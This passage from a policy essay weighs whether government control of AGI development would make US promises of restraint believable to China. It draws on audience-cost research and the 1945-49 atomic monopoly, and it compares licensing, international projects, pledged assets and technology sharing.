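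*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) tries to address such concerns through better project design, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralize. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new models. A separate division would follow rivals' progress and plan for events such as a threatened attack, a stolen model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. She wants the project's leaders to decide from the beginning how they would use a decisive advantage without violence and while leaving adversaries their sovereignty. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says leaders should turn to diplomacy if it proves impossible.

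A board of that kind would make a sudden change of policy harder to hide from Congress. It would do less to reassure a rival, because its members' expertise would be in AI accidents. They might approve a model as safe and well controlled even though the rival objected to Washington having that much control over it. Congress could also abolish the board or replace its members.

### Do democracies make more believable promises?

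Some political scientists think promises from democracies deserve more trust. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home. He called this an audience cost, and suggested that democratic leaders face it more reliably, so foreigners take their threats more seriously. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin applied similar reasoning to agreements, arguing that governments make more credible commitments when legislatures take part, and that leaders who bypass them lose credibility. Charles Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), attributed democracies' reliability to their openness, orderly changes of leader and constitutional limits.

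Other researchers doubt that democracies' threats are much more credible. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, found that elites in many dictatorships can punish a leader who backs down, so those governments can make believable threats too. The exceptions include regimes that one person dominates. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser rechecked the historical cases behind earlier studies and found no good evidence that democracies' threats worked better.

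The record on alliances is mixed as well. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that changing majorities make it hard for democracies to keep commitments their voters no longer want. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that democracies were less likely to break their alliances but major powers were more likely to, and the United States is both a democracy and a major power.

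Most of this research concerns threats and alliances rather than promises not to act. Jack Levy and colleagues (2015) came closer in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, a survey experiment with American respondents. A president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then entered it lost support, but less than one who threatened to fight and then didn't. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 experiment from which Takei also concluded that audience costs can make reassurances credible. Beijing cannot learn from either experiment how voters would react if breaking the promise made the United States dominant.

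Martin and Lipson credit an active legislature, open government and limits on leaders with helping democracies keep their promises, and a secret state project would weaken all three. During the Second World War, only a few members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A democracy that wanted to be trusted to keep its promises would have to run its project far more openly than that.

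### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That period is the closest historical test of whether state control makes a promise of restraint believable.

The Army ran the wartime project, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and operated plants under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. It also banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret by default. Contractors still ran the plants, but no private company could own a bomb or the material for one. If the argument for state control is right, American promises about the bomb should have been unusually easy to believe.

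In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage the world's most dangerous atomic activities, including uranium mines and enrichment plants, and would inspect the rest. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

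Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the controls would come afterward. At the end of 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow later vetoed it in the Security Council.

Historians give several explanations for the Soviet refusal. Inspectors would have found Soviet mines and plants while the United States still had its bombs, so if the plan had collapsed halfway, Moscow would have given up its secrets for nothing. Moscow also expected Washington's friends to dominate the voting in the authority. It didn't help that the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech.

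It is also possible that no offer would have worked. In August 1945, ten months before the plan existed, Stalin set up a committee under his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, to build a bomb. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. The dates support his account of why the Soviet program began, but they don't show whether Stalin would have ended it for a better offer, because Washington never proposed giving up its bombs first.

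None of these explanations depends on who owned the bomb at home. Because the state owned the plants, no company could refuse to hand one over, and Washington could deliver what it offered. Moscow doubted that Washington wanted to. The Soviet ambassador, Nikolai Novikov, reported in September 1946 that American policy served monopoly capital and aimed at world supremacy. Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act the month before, but it evidently hadn't convinced Novikov that the government was independent of big business.

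Britain had more reason to trust the United States, but the United States broke a promise to the British when it set up the state monopoly. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic cooperation after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the agreement. The American copy was in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the project, meant naval equipment. The 1946 act then ended most cooperation. Martin's argument would predict that a legislature can easily break a promise it has never seen.

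The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, which is some evidence that a democracy can show restraint. Truman strengthened that evidence in July 1948 by refusing to move the bombs from civilian to military custody. But the United States had only about 50 bombs that summer, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The advantage wasn't decisive, so the case can't show what a government would do with a decisive one. It does show how a rival reacted to a state monopoly, since Moscow spied, rejected the offer and built its own bomb as fast as it could.

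### The calls for nationalization in 2026

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centers a regulated utility. They mention China only as a source of cheap competing models and don't discuss how its government might react. Their proposal might worry Beijing less than a military project would, because they want the public laboratories to be open and to cooperate with other scientists, but a later administration could keep the laboratories and end that openness.

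The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes a harder line in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which opens with the danger that "oligarchs" pose to Americans' jobs, freedom and lives. Its subtitle calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. An American reader may take this as an argument for public control, but a Chinese official could see a takeover on those grounds as the government seizing a weapon.

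Politicians have mostly discussed state ownership as a way to raise money or respond to an emergency. In June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A shareholding meant to pay dividends would give the state less control than a takeover, but Beijing would have to guess whether the government would stop there. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. Triolo interprets this as contingency planning.

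Triolo gives more thought than the others to foreign reactions. He warns in The Cairo Review that each government may mistake the other's growing control for militarization. He wants talks with China, on subjects such as testing dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, before both governments decide that only state control is safe.

The companies are asking for regulation instead of ownership. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving the government authority to block training or releases and having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

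### Arrangements between private and state control

| Arrangement | Danger that the government exploits its lead | Danger of unauthorized harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private companies | Little change, if officials can block models but not take them | Lower | Congress could add a power to take models |
| Approval by both company and Congress | Lower | Little change | Both may agree in a crisis |
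| International project | Lower, if allies can stop it | Lower, if it is well guarded | The rival may have no real vote |
| Assets held abroad as a pledge | Lower, if the pledge is large enough | Lower only if accidents also forfeit it | Hard to price and possible to seize |
| Technology sharing | Lower, because the rival stays close | Possibly higher, with more holders | Fails once the gap is too wide |

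*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how licensing could develop in stages. Companies would report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and open their data centers to audits. Regulators could eventually block the release of a dangerous model. A licensing law that gave officials no right to use the models would probably alarm a rival less than a state project would. But it would not stop the government from buying what it wanted.

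Congress could forbid the government from using AI for a first strike or similar acts of domination unless both Congress and the developer approved. If a president had an even chance of persuading each, and their decisions were independent, the chance of getting both approvals would be one in four.

In a crisis they would not be independent. Three days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress authorized force by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Presidents also act without Congress. Patell and Guest mention the American strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025, each of which the administration at the time defended as needing no approval from Congress. The company's veto would count only while the company kept the model on its own computers. Many Americans would also object to giving executives a vote on military action.

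Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its proposal on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 percent. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, and each would keep part of the encrypted model.

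Deploying a model or changing its basic rules would take two-thirds of the votes, so Washington could not do either alone. This would protect a rival better than a national project would, if the allies were willing to vote no. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own chips.

China would get much less. It could join as an ordinary member, but the nine founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Countries that stayed out could receive a commitment that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they were "in good standing." A country would lose that standing by training a very large model without permission. The project itself would vote on who qualified, so China would depend on a promise that the other side could end.

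Patell and Guest ask when a government should get its pledged assets back. If the date were fixed, an aggressive government could wait for it and then attack. Pledging chips in a foreign country avoids this, because the United States never needs to take them home. Another option is to return the assets some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give the rival time to catch up or negotiate.

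Chips also become outdated within a few years, so Washington would have to keep sending new ones. A rival that saw the shipments stop would have an early warning. State ownership would make this pledge easier to arrange, because the government would already own the chips.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The paper compares this arrangement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy.

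Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in installments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply. The bargain can therefore survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

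The size of the gap matters. Suppose being first is worth 100 to either side, and a deal is worth 35 to the laggard and leaves the leader 20 worse off.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | To race, worth 45 | To share, since a race would cost it 45 | Race |
| 30% | The deal, worth 35 | To share, since a race would cost it 30 | Deal |
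| 5% | The deal, worth 35 | To race, since a race would cost it only 5 | Race |

The example simplifies the model, which covers both sides' research over time. It matches the finding that, when the rewards for coming first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

Sharing the technology deals with the rival's fear more directly than any domestic check, because it limits the shift in power itself. A state project could make this easier, since a president could hand over research without a company's consent. But sharing would require Washington to give China the kind of technology that export controls now keep from it, and it would put dangerous capabilities in more hands. The two governments would also have to start while China could still credibly return to the race. If the American lead grew from months to years, Beijing could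 no longer make the threat that had made the bargain believable, and Washington would have no reason to share.
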